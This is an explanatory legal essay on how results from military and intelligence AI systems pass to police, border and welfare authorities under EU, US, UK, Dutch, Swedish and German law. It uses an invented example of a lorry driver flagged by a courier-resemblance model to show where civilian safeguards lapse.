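# When military and intelligence AI outputs reach police, border and welfare decisions

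## What is a defence-exempt AI output, and how can it reach a civilian decision?

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence to sort intercepted communications, recognise faces and vehicles, and pick out people who may be dangerous. Laws on AI and data protection usually exempt this work, but its tools and results sometimes reach civilian authorities. A police force may buy software that an intelligence service already uses, or a border or benefits official may act on a name that an intelligence system picked out. The civilian decision then rests partly on a system to which civilian rules never applied.

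An *exempt system* is an AI system outside ordinary AI or data protection rules because it serves military, defence or national security purposes. Its *output* is anything it produces, such as a score, match, flag, ranking, summary or list of names. *Civilian agencies* are police, border and immigration authorities, and offices that decide on welfare, tax, health or licences. Police are included, although they also deal with terrorism, because the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, regulates law enforcement's use of AI.

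The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) sort AI outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, which leave different amounts of room for human judgement. A recommendation becomes a decision when a computer applies it automatically, even if its wording stays the same. The guidelines exclude much ordinary software, such as a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month, or a program that only follows fixed rules written by people. Expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded, do count as AI, so the boundary is not sharp, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Several of the best documented transfers involved plain searches or human analysts, so they are better evidence about the routes that results take than about modern AI.

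Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, bases the national security exemption on the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state alone, and on the operational needs of security work. For military uses, it cites public international law as the more suitable framework, especially where lethal force is involved. The operational needs are largely secrecy and speed. Notifying a suspected spy that a system has flagged him would undermine the investigation, and a crew tracking an incoming missile has no time to complete paperwork.

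The exemption leaves outsiders able to see very little. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national AI rules, found comparable exemptions across its sample. The rules that do govern defence AI are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. The exemption's boundary is also unclear. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), points out that EU law defines national security and public security by much the same interests and threats. The EU's Court of Justice separates them mainly by how serious and specific the threat is, while national security and public security agencies increasingly work together.

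### What can move

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis management technologies, lists algorithms, datasets, expertise and organisational routines among the things that move between military, policing, border and humanitarian settings. Distinguishing them helps because each brings a different problem.

A police force can receive software with no data in it and load its own records, but a trained model is already shaped by the data on which developers trained it. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which is mainly about commercial models entering military use, warns that developers have been unable or unwilling to remove personal information from training data. The same problem would arise if a military model moved into civilian use. Recipients of underlying data, such as call records or fingerprints, can draw their own conclusions, whereas a result already contains one. Staff can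 also bring their methods with them. An analyst who joins a police unit from an intelligence service may still treat every weak lead as worth storing, which is sensible in a job where the worst mistake is to miss something.

Military and intelligence AI reaches civilian decisions in two recurring ways. In a *tool transfer*, a civilian agency starts using software that was built for or first used in military or intelligence work. In an *output transfer*, the exempt body keeps its system and passes a result to a civilian agency.

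Output transfers are much harder to detect than transfers of the system itself. A police force that buys software leaves a trail of tenders, contracts and invoices, and ends up with a system that an auditor can test. An output transfer may consist of one line in a database or a telephone call. The recipient buys and installs nothing, and may not know that AI was involved. The law also applies more clearly when the system itself is transferred. Under Recital 24, an exempt system that someone uses for law enforcement or another civilian purpose, even temporarily, comes within the AI Act, and whoever uses it that way should make sure it complies. It is less clear whether passing on a result alone counts as using the system.

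None of this makes transfer improper in itself, and it can be both lawful and useful. An intelligence service that learns of a planned bombing ought to tell the police, and if a military drone can find a child missing on a mountainside, the military should probably use it. The Council of the EU's *Data protection in law enforcement* describes EU rules on police data as a way to help data flow between member states as well as to protect individuals. The question is whether civilian safeguards apply as soon as the output is put to civilian use.

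### One flag, followed step by step

This example is invented, but the EU rules in it are real. An intelligence service wants to find couriers who carry money for an armed group. Its system was trained on the phone and travel records of forty known couriers and scores other people by how similar their records are. A lorry driver who crosses the EU's external border every week and swaps SIM cards to avoid roaming charges scores 0.81 out of 1.

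The analyst knows that the score measures resemblance, not the probability that the driver is a courier, and she uses it only to decide whose file to open next. The system has no field for a person's occupation, so the score doesn't account for the innocent explanation. At this stage nobody owes the driver notice or reasons, and an appeal would make little sense because nothing has happened to him yet. Accuracy testing should still take place, but whether it does depends on the service's own rules.

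The analyst has no time to open the file this month, so she adds the driver to a watchlist, a government list of people whom officials regard as security risks, which police can search. The entry gives his name, his date of birth and the words "possible courier, check on contact". It leaves out the score, the cut-off, the small number of cases behind the model, and the fact that she has not yet looked into him.

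A duty to describe reliability would help most at this point, and EU law contains one. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, governs how police and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data. As far as possible, they must separate facts from personal assessments and, when they send data on, add what the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete, reliable and current it is. If the data proves wrong, they must tell the recipient without delay. But as Verfassungsblog explains, the directive excludes national security activities, within limits set by the Court of Justice. The service that best understands the flag's weakness may therefore have no duty under the directive to record it. The police have that duty when they pass the entry on, but by then they lack the information to fulfil it.

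A week later an officer checks the lorry's papers and the screen shows a hit. The officer holds the driver for two hours, searches the cab and finds nothing. The screen doesn't show whether the entry came from a machine, an informant or a foreign partner. The officer's search was a database lookup, which is not AI on the European Commission's reading, so the AI Act's requirements for police systems may not apply to the roadside check. Yet those requirements are meant for situations much like the driver's. *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*, by the law firm Timelex, explains the Act's reasoning that a badly tested system may single people out unjustly, and that an opaque one can hamper the right to a fair trial, the right of defence and the presumption of innocence.

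These duties have also not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for many high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027.

At the roadside, the driver should get at least a reason for the stop that a court can later examine and some way to challenge the entry behind it. The Law Enforcement Directive also prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that cause a person legal or similarly significant harm, unless the law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The presence of an officer may take the stop outside that rule, even if the officer only acted on what the screen showed.

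The stop adds a second entry to the driver's file, "stopped, counter-terrorism check". Anyone who reads the file later may take the two entries for independent evidence against the driver, although the second exists only because of the first. The original flag stays unchanged unless somebody tells the intelligence service that the search found nothing.

Some months later, the driver's hours fall and he claims housing support. Every month the benefits office receives a file of people with open security markers, and its software suspends payment to anyone in it. The analyst suggested only that someone should look at this man, but the software has suspended his payments without any person deciding to do so. The directive allows police data to be used outside criminal justice only if EU or national law authorises it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection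 law, then normally governs the new use.

The full set of civilian duties should apply here. The office should tell the driver that it is stopping the money, give him a reason specific enough to answer, and offer an appeal to someone who can examine the basis for the marker. Somebody should also have tested whether a resemblance to couriers is relevant to a claim for housing support. The caseworker can do almost none of this. She can confirm that the marker exists, but an appeal limited to that point would do little to help the driver.

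### Purpose limitation and function creep

The oldest legal answer to the driver's problem is *purpose limitation*, the rule that personal data gathered for one purpose may not be used freely for another. Both the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive require organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbid later processing that is incompatible with them. Under the directive, police may still reuse data for another criminal justice purpose if the law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate.

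How much the purpose limitation principle prevents is open to dispute. Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the principle in the name of national security. Vogiatzoglou and Stefano Fantin have proposed building the limits into police software, so that it pauses at a doubtful use until a human clears it. Kornweitz replies that a pause can also harm people, such as someone who can't get documents until the processing finishes. A pause could likewise harm a welfare claimant waiting for rent money.

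Critics call the gradual widening of a system's purposes *function creep*. Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, is a standard example, though it involves no military system. Since 2003 it has helped establish which member state is responsible for an asylum claim. A 2013 regulation added law enforcement purposes, allowing national authorities and Europol, the EU police agency, to request comparisons against it (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Peter Hustinx, then the EU's data protection supervisor, had objected to the plan, saying that the existence of the data did not justify a new use with such serious consequences, and that the Commission had not explained why asylum seekers should be singled out (The Register, 2012).

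The term "function creep" circulated for years without a careful definition, until the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defined it in *The concept of function creep* (2021) as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" to the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. The "proper activity" is what people understand the system to be for. The change is transformative because it alters the kind of thing the system does, and imperceptible because each step looks like a modest extension of the last. In a summary for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops distinguishes creep from innovation because the concern is partly about the change itself and partly about the failure to acknowledge that it needs debate. Eurodac is a borderline case by that test, since legislators made the change openly and the supervisor publicly fought it.

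Creep and transfer can each occur without the other. French intelligence law has allowed algorithmic analysis of communications metadata since 2015, and Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* describes how the authorities have since extended it to websites, messaging apps and web searches, all within an exempt system. The lorry driver's case is nearly the reverse, because the intelligence service's system has not changed but other organisations use its output for a new purpose. Koops's definition centres on the activity of one system, so it fits a tool transfer better than an output transfer. The older *Function creep and privacy*, from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, fits the driver's case better because its definition includes linking systems or data meant for one function to systems that have another.

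Kornweitz's more basic objection is that talk of creep makes repurposing sound exceptional when it is normal. Developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and the possibility of a new use can do damage before anyone processes any data. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the Americans. The Programme said that Palantir had no access to its database of aid recipients. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, also regards creep as inherent in innovation, but adds that data lose quality when they are transferred, a risk that gets less attention than privacy. The driver's flag was affected more by this loss of quality than by any single misuse.

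Koops, as Kornweitz reports, recommends regular reviews in which those responsible assess how a system functions, discuss the effects of any creep, and then either justify the change or make it more acceptable. This is feasible after a tool transfer, because the agency that uses the software can examine both its workings and its consequences. After an output transfer, no single body can examine both, because the intelligence service that can inspect the model does not see the suspended payment, and the benefits office that does see it has no access to the model.

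## What do the exemptions cover, and when do they end?

A law can exempt security work by organisation, such as the army, or by purpose, such as national defence. An exemption by organisation would let an intelligence service do police work without following civilian rules. An exemption by purpose ends when the system's purpose changes, whoever holds the system. The EU AI Act exempts by purpose, but a system's purpose is hard to determine when several bodies use its results.

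### Article 2(3), clause by clause

Article 2(3) of the Act first excludes areas outside EU law and preserves member states' powers over national security. Its main exemption then removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone markets, supplies or uses them "exclusively" for the purposes of the military, defence or national security.

"Exclusively" means that one civilian use is enough to bring a system within the Act, while "in so far" keeps its security use exempt. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act confirms that an intelligence service may go on using a system for exempt purposes after the police start using the same one. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, adds that when an exempt system is later put to civilian use, the new user has to check compliance before starting. Neither text sets a minimum period,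 so an army system that police borrow for one football match is within the Act for that match. Recital 24 can't create obligations on its own, but it mostly spells out what "exclusively" already implies. Conversely, when an army adopts a commercial product, that use falls outside the Act.

The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so it also covers a private company that runs a system for an intelligence service. For the same reason, it does not cover police work done by an intelligence service. Some services support criminal investigations, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system used for that purpose as potentially high-risk, the Act's category for permitted but closely regulated uses. The Commission also considers Europol and Frontex, the EU's border agency, to be covered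 by the Act.

The last part of Article 2(3) covers only the outputs of systems that nobody has placed on the market or put into service in the EU. The Act normally applies to foreign providers and users of AI if the output is used in the EU, but this clause makes an exception where the output is used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army can therefore buy analysis from a system running in the United States without bringing that system under the Act. If the police used the same analysis against ordinary crime, the exception would no longer apply. Article 2(3) has no matching clause for the outputs of a system inside the EU, which becomes a problem when a domestic service passes on a list of names.

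### National security and public security

Everything above depends on what counts as national security. The Court of Justice defined it in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a judgment on French and Belgian laws that made telecommunications companies keep records of their customers' communications. The Court held that national security is a state's overriding interest in protecting its core functions and its society's most basic interests. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. Citing later judgments, the European Commission notes that road safety and the organisation of the courts fall outside the definition.

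The Court contrasted threats of this kind with the general, permanent risk of tensions, disturbances or serious crime, which is a matter of public security. Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog, reads the Court's test of seriousness and specificity as partly about time, separating a threat that is present or foreseeable from one that is always there. She points out that nobody can apply such a test when a developer first puts a system on the market. The courier model from the previous section, for example, is doing national security work when it looks for people who fund an armed group. If the group dissolves and its couriers start carrying money for drug dealers, the same model with the same settings is now looking for ordinary criminals, and no event marks when its purpose changed.

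Governments defend the breadth of the exemption by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the rule cited in recital 24. They argue that if the EU has no power to regulate an intelligence service, it should not gain that power by regulating the service's suppliers. This argument has some force, because a regulator that could demand a contractor's technical files would learn how the service's system works, and the service would lose its secrecy even though it was not itself regulated. Member states had already sought an almost identical clause in 2021, in negotiations over a separate regulation on electronic privacy.

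Vogiatzoglou writes that the clause "arguably" goes against *La Quadrature du Net*. In that case, the Court limited the national security exclusion to purely governmental activity, and held that EU law applies when a state places obligations on companies in a field that EU law covers. The AI Act, by contrast, also exempts private companies. She argues that the Court's case law should override an ordinary regulation because it interprets the treaties.

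Her argument is more convincing for data protection than for the AI Act. The Court was deciding whether existing EU privacy law covered companies that a state had ordered to keep data, not whether every later EU law must regulate the security work of private firms. The EU's legislators can normally choose to regulate less than the treaties allow, but they have not used the AI Act to narrow data protection. Article 2(7), as restated in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, leaves the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive unaffected. So a contractor's system can be exempt from the AI Act while the contractor is still bound by data protection law.

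The exemption may also matter less in practice than on paper. Security agencies often lack the money and staff to build their own systems, and a company that sells to both police and intelligence services must either make its product comply with the Act or maintain two versions. Vogiatzoglou suspects that building a separate product to avoid the Act would often not pay. Whether it does depends on the size of the contract, and a large defence supplier may find it worthwhile.

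### What duties begin, and when

A system that loses the exemption falls under the Act, but the Act imposes few duties on many of the systems it covers. The heavier duties apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, meaning the body that uses the system under its own authority, must follow the instructions and assign human oversight. Public bodies generally also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a deployer's decision can ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in it.

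The European Commission published its draft interpretation of the high-risk list on 19 May 2026. The interpretation will not be binding even when final, but regulators will probably start from it.

| Civilian use | High-risk in the draft | Outside the high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Profiling people to find suspects; assessing a particular person's risk of offending | Crime maps that don't profile individuals; number plate readers; detection of weapons or gunshots |
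| Borders and migration | Risk scores for individual travellers; help in deciding asylum, visa and residence applications | Aggregate forecasts of traveller numbers; systems solely for search and rescue |
| Benefits | Evaluating eligibility for essential public assistance | Separate procedural functions that don't influence a person's case |
| Tax and customs | Criminal investigations, where the use matches one on the police list | Administrative work on duties, tariffs and non-punitive compliance |

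Military software that finds abandoned weapons in drone footage could therefore pass to the police with few new obligations, while software that ranks people by suspicion could not. The last row of the table is less reassuring, because an AI system that uses security information to choose whom to audit for tax could fall outside the police category if the audit is administrative, although being singled out may feel much the same to the taxpayer either way.

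Police also get concessions that benefits offices don't. They register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, and they may start using a system before the usual conformity assessment in exceptional cases of public security. Some governments want even lighter duties. According to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation of Commission Guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), Ireland warned in January 2026, on behalf of a group of member states, against guidelines that would undermine existing police capabilities through disproportionate or overly broad requirements.

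The high-risk duties for all of these uses start on 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market or in service before then, the European Union's amending regulation applies the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. According to the general chapter of the European Commission's draft, AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases have until the end of 2030 if they are in place before 2 August 2027. A police force that takes over an army's system in early 2027 might therefore use it for more than three years before the high-risk duties apply. It is unclear whether a system used only by the military before December 2027 and passed to the police afterwards would also count as an older system.

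The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and one of them could immediately apply to a transferred security tool. Article 5 forbids AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The courier model's resemblance scores look very much like profiling. An intelligence service may run the model, but police who ran it on drivers with no prior grounds for suspicion would risk breaking the law today. The risk of enforcement seems small so far. About a year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action over them.

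### Exemptions in other laws

EU data protection law has its own exclusion for national security, to which *La Quadrature du Net* applies directly. Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment to mean that the law still applies where a private company or the police originally collected the data. On that reading, the law would cover much intelligence work, including the courier model, whose phone records come from telephone companies. The Court's reasoning clearly covers a company's duty to keep records and hand them over, but it may not cover everything an intelligence service later does with them, such as training a model. Governments will probably resist extending it that far.

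The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence. It also lets states choose not to apply the convention to AI activities "related to" protecting their national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law, including human rights obligations. "Related to" is a much looser test than "exclusively", and the convention has no equivalent of recital 24 to mark where the exemption ends. Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, which the same organisation oversees, does not exclude national security. A person wronged by a security system in Europe can therefore still bring a human rights claim, but has to show that their rights were violated, not just that nobody carried out a test.

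The United Kingdom applies lighter data protection rules to its intelligence services rather than exempting them entirely. The Data Protection Act 2018 has separate parts for general processing, for law enforcement, and for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Each part allows further exemptions where national security requires them. A minister's certificate is conclusive evidence that it does, although a person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government designate joint work by police and intelligence services, where national security requires it, so that the lighter intelligence rules also govern the police's part. Under recital 24, by contrast, civilian duties apply to a security system once it reaches the police.

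In the United States, two White House memoranda of April 2025, one on how federal agencies use AI and one on how they buy it, exclude AI that is part of a *national security system*. A federal information security statute defines this category to include any information system that an agency or its contractor uses and whose function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, military command or weapons. It also includes systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except routine business applications such as payroll.

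The word "involves" could make a large difference for mixed systems. The EU's rules apply to a platform that serves both an intelligence agency and an immigration office, because it is not exclusively for national security. Under the American definition, the same platform involves intelligence activities, so an agency could argue that all of it is exempt from the civilian rules.

The US memorandum on use suits output transfers better than the AI Act in one respect, because it treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Agencies have to test such AI before using it, assess its impact and offer people a way to appeal. But if the output comes from a national security system, the exclusion for such systems appears to exempt the AI that most needs testing.

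### A licensed system and a shared platform

If police license an army's system for ranking suspects, Recital 24 brings the system within the Act and makes the police responsible for its compliance. The police may also take on the provider's obligations, because Article 25, as the European Commission summarises it, can apply them to anyone who makes an AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose.

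That would be hard for a police force to manage alone, because it did not build the system and may not be allowed to see the data behind it. The 2026 amendments help a little by requiring the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. But they release a provider from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk, which a defence supplier could easily write into its standard terms. It is also unclear whether the duties bind a supplier whose system was entirely outside the Act when it was sold. The police would still have to comply, so it would be sensible to obtain the documents before signing the licence. A later section describes some of the practical problems German police forces met when buying intelligence software.

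Under the European Commission's draft, a single platform that serves both police and an intelligence service should count as high-risk if its police use is on the high-risk list. The same applies to systems that the two bodies develop together. The provider has to make the whole product comply, but only the police take on the deployer's duties. A supplier can't avoid this by ruling out police work in its terms of service if its sales material promotes high-risk uses, because the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose.

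Even if the provider tests the shared platform thoroughly for police work, the service might load a data source that nobody tested. If the service's result then appears on a police officer's screen, the software complies with the Act, but the result may have had none of the checks that the police would have to make on their own results.

### A list of names

The exemptions are least clear when an intelligence service runs a model on its own computers and sends the police only the output, such as a list of forty names.

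There is a good argument that the AI Act does not apply. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain a deployer's authority over a system as responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used. Police who receive a list control neither, so they are probably not deployers. If they are not, the people on the list could not demand an explanation from them under Article 86. The intelligence service doesn't seem to have a deployer's duties either, because the Commission's draft places a system outside the Act if only intelligence authorities use it and they act exclusively outside law enforcement.

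The opposing argument is that an intelligence service that runs a model to supply the police with suspects is hardly using it exclusively for national security. The European Commission reads "use" broadly, to include building a system into the services and processes of whoever uses it. Annex III also covers systems used "on behalf of" the police. The Commission explains that phrase mainly in terms of private companies doing outsourced work, but the aim is to prevent circumvention, and an intelligence service can provide a way round the rules just as well as a contractor.

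On this view, whether the system stays exempt depends on why the service ran the model. If it was looking for couriers for its own purposes and noticed that one of them also deals in stolen cars, his name is a by-product and the system probably stays exempt. If the police asked the service to run four thousand drivers through the model, the service was doing police work and the exemption should end. A standing arrangement to send new names every month falls somewhere between these two cases. The list looks the same in all three. Only the service's records show why it ran the model, and the police, the court and the people on the list will rarely see them.

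Neither set of Commission guidelines answers the question, although two passages come close. The draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This is meant to stop developers from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. An intelligence model that automatically feeds a police risk score might count as part of one system under this rule. A list sent by email probably would not, and if the police only search it for a name, the civilian side may not be using AI.

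The draft does cover the system that receives such information. One of its examples of a high-risk system is a border tool that combines a traveller's history, travel patterns and watchlist matches into a risk score. That tool will have to meet the Act's standards. But Article 26 requires the border agency to ensure that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative only to the extent that it controls that data. The agency has little control over a watchlist entry that an intelligence service wrote.

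The other passage, in the 2025 guidelines, concerns foreign authorities. The Act exempts them when they use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation that adequately protect fundamental rights. Recital 22 adds that the European authorities receiving the outputs remain accountable for using them in line with EU law. There is no equivalent sentence for outputs from a domestic intelligence service, so police may have clearer instructions for handling outputs from a foreign authority than from their own country's intelligence service.

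The Commission or the Court could extend the same accountability to domestic lists without regulating how an intelligence service builds its models, because it would bind only the police who act on the names. Until one of them does, the main legal limits on such a list are data protection law and the statutes that allow the service to share it.

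## By what legal routes do soldiers and spies pass results to civilian agencies?

Laws that let an army or intelligence service share information rarely distinguish an informant's tip from a model's score. Their conditions concern matters such as how serious the suspected crime is, how the service obtained the information, or what the recipient may do with it. American law mostly encourages sharing, while German constitutional law treats each transfer from an intelligence service to the police as a new intrusion that needs its own justification.

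### United States

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Act generally stops soldiers from carrying out searches and arrests for the police, but not from passing on what they have seen. It doesn't normally cover National Guard troops under a state governor's command.

A separate statute that Congress passed in 1981, now 10 U.S.C. 271, lets the Secretary of Defense give federal, state and local police any information collected "during the normal course of military training or operations" that may be relevant to a breach of federal or state law, however minor. If a drone crew on a training flight films someone dumping waste in a river, the footage can go to the police. Military planners must also take police needs into account where practicable, and the secretary must ensure that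 relevant intelligence reaches the police promptly, as far as national security permits.

The main limit is the phrase "normal course". Defense Department rules forbid commanders to create a mission mainly to help the police. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a search by a Navy investigator in Georgia. He had searched a file-sharing network for known child abuse images on any computer in Washington state, whether or not its owner had a link to the military. He found some on a civilian's computer and passed the result to the police. The court held that the search broke the restrictions on military involvement in policing, but it let the prosecution use the evidence. The software that produced the result matched files against a list of known images and did not use a learned model.

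Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs the intelligence agencies. They must follow procedures that the Attorney General has approved when handling information about Americans. These procedures may let an agency keep and share incidentally obtained information that may indicate a breach, serious or not, of federal, state, local or foreign law. The order also lets the agencies lend equipment, technical knowledge and expert staff to other federal bodies, and to local police when lives are in danger, so it covers the sharing of tools as well as outputs. Section 702, a separate surveillance statute with its own sharing rules, is the subject of a later section.

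Both American rules are based on the assumption that soldiers and spies come across crimes by accident during other work. That assumption is weaker for an AI system that sorts everything an agency collects. Adding a smuggling category to a model built to detect terrorist couriers takes little effort, and the smugglers it detects are then hard to call incidental.

### Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden

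In Britain, the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets MI5 disclose information to help prevent or detect serious crime, or for any criminal proceedings. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced joint processing, in which the police and an intelligence service share responsibility for the same data from the start. A minister must consult the Information Commissioner before designating such processing, and the designation lasts up to five years. A person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal.

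The government argued that officers who work on one dataset should not have to apply two sets of rules to it. But the police rules that no longer apply require officers to separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible, and to distinguish suspects from victims and witnesses. The intelligence rules have no equivalent. A weak assessment like the one about the lorry driver could therefore enter a joint dataset without the label that police would normally have to give it.

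The Dutch intelligence services pass on information in a written official notice, called an *ambtsbericht*. If the civilian service, the AIVD, or its military counterpart, the MIVD, finds information relevant to a criminal case, it may send a notice to a designated national prosecutor. The prosecutor can ask to inspect the underlying material to judge whether the notice is correct. Ministries, the immigration service and mayors can also receive notices. These are usually a few sentences long and give the service's conclusion without its sources.

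Two other provisions of the Dutch intelligence act of 2017 apply directly to AI outputs. The services must attach an indication of reliability, or a reference to the source, to the data they process. They also may not take or promote measures against a person solely on the results of automated data analysis. Under these rules, an analyst could not have sent the driver's name to the police based on his score alone. The defence is still at a disadvantage, because the prosecutor may inspect material that the defendant's lawyer never sees. For this reason, when the Dutch Supreme Court accepted intelligence material as evidence in 2006, it told courts to treat it with caution.

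Sweden has changed its rules several times. Its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, intercepts communications that cross the border. From 2009 only the government and the armed forces could give it assignments, and in 2013 the Security Police and the national criminal police gained the same right. A special court must approve the interception. Since 2020, police have been able to receive FRA reports on a subject while a criminal investigation into it is open. They may use the reports to follow a threat, but a companion law bans them from using the reports to investigate crimes. The ban is difficult to enforce because officers who have read a report can't forget the leads it suggested.

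### Germany's separation of police and intelligence data

The research service of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, says that the country's police and intelligence services are separate organisations, have different tasks and powers, and cannot freely share data. Lawyers dispute how much of this separation the constitution requires, but Germany's highest court has held that the limits on data sharing follow from the fundamental right to control one's personal information.

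In a judgment on a shared counter-terrorism database, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2013) held that intelligence services and the police may exchange data only in exceptional cases. If the data could lead to police action, the transfer must serve "an exceptionally significant public interest". Intelligence services may watch people secretly, on limited grounds and long before any danger arises, partly because they have no police powers. The police can use force, so they generally act openly and need a danger or a suspicion first. The Court wrote that "The legal order does not allow for a secret police", because police with free access to intelligence files could combine secret surveillance with the power to use force.

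The Federal Constitutional Court's *Bavarian Protection of the Constitution Act* (2022), a judgment on Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, sets out a test for such transfers. A service may pass on data it gathered by intelligence methods only if the law could have allowed the recipient to collect the same data itself, for the new purpose, by comparably intrusive means. The purpose must be important enough, and the individual case must provide enough facts to justify the transfer. Both thresholds depend on who receives the data.

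| Recipient | Purpose | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Protecting a particularly weighty interest, such as life or the security of the state | At least an identifiable danger |
| Prosecutors | Prosecuting a particularly serious offence | A suspicion based on specific facts |
| Other offices that can take coercive action | As for police | As for police |
| Offices that can't take coercive action | Protecting a particularly weighty interest | Possibly less, depending on how intrusive the surveillance was |
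| Foreign authorities | As for their German counterparts | The same, plus a check on data protection and human rights |

Roughly, an identifiable danger requires facts that point to a foreseeable kind of event and to particular people who would be involved in it, but the danger need not be imminent.

The Court said that it does not apply the test rigidly. Taken literally, the test would block almost every transfer, because no law could give the police the general powers of an intelligence service. In practice, a transfer to the police has to meet the conditions that apply when the police themselves carry out highly intrusive secret surveillance.

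This test fits AI outputs better than the AI Act does. It covers data that an intelligence service collected and "information derived therefrom", so a score computed from phone records should count, although nobody collected the score. The Court also refused to relax the rules for data that came from mild surveillance. It reasoned that intelligence services combine and filter large amounts of material, so one harmless item is weak evidence that a result involved little intrusion. A model that scores millions of travel records is an extreme example of this filtering.

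The Federal Constitutional Court's *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020) held that data mining makes the use of a joint police and intelligence database more intrusive and must serve particularly weighty interests. The Court declared void part of the provision that allowed data mining. In a 2023 judgment, covered in the next section, it also limited the police's analysis of their own data. The Court's 2020 judgment on foreign surveillance exempted reports from the sharing conditions if they only inform the federal government's political decisions.

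### A bomb plot and a stolen phone

Suppose the German domestic intelligence service lawfully intercepts messages in which two members of an extremist group discuss leaving a bomb at a railway station next weekend. Lives are at stake, and the messages identify a place, a time and two people, so the danger is identifiable. A court could have authorised the police to intercept the same messages for the same purpose. The service may therefore tell the police, and it may also tell prosecutors if the facts support a suspicion of a particularly serious offence.

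If the service had only a model's score for one of the men, and no messages, the result would probably be different. The interest at stake would be just as weighty, but a score showing that he resembles past attackers does not point to any foreseeable event. For AI outputs, the requirement of specific facts may often be harder to meet than the requirement that the crime be serious.

In the same messages, a third member boasts of stealing a phone from a shop. The police could not have intercepted private messages to solve one theft, and theft is not a particularly serious offence. Under the Court's test, the service therefore cannot share the confession, even if it is clear.

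The German Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Constitutional complaint challenging the sharing of personal data collected by domestic intelligence* (2022) explains why the court's September order found the federal sharing rules unconstitutional. The grounds for sharing included some offences that were not particularly serious, and any other offence if the offender had certain aims or motives. The rules required neither an identifiable danger nor a suspicion based on facts, and did not make officials document transfers precisely enough.

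KM8's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2024), a constitutional complaint that a Berlin law firm filed for eight climate activists, quotes the replacement rules, which took effect on 30 December 2023. The service must now inform prosecutors if specific facts suggest an offence with a maximum sentence of at least ten years. A maximum of five years is enough if the offender acted to advance or support an extremist movement. Ordinary theft carries up to five years in Germany, so the wording seems to require the service to report the third member if he stole the phone for the group. KM8 argues that this rule is almost identical to one in the state of Hesse that the Court had already rejected.

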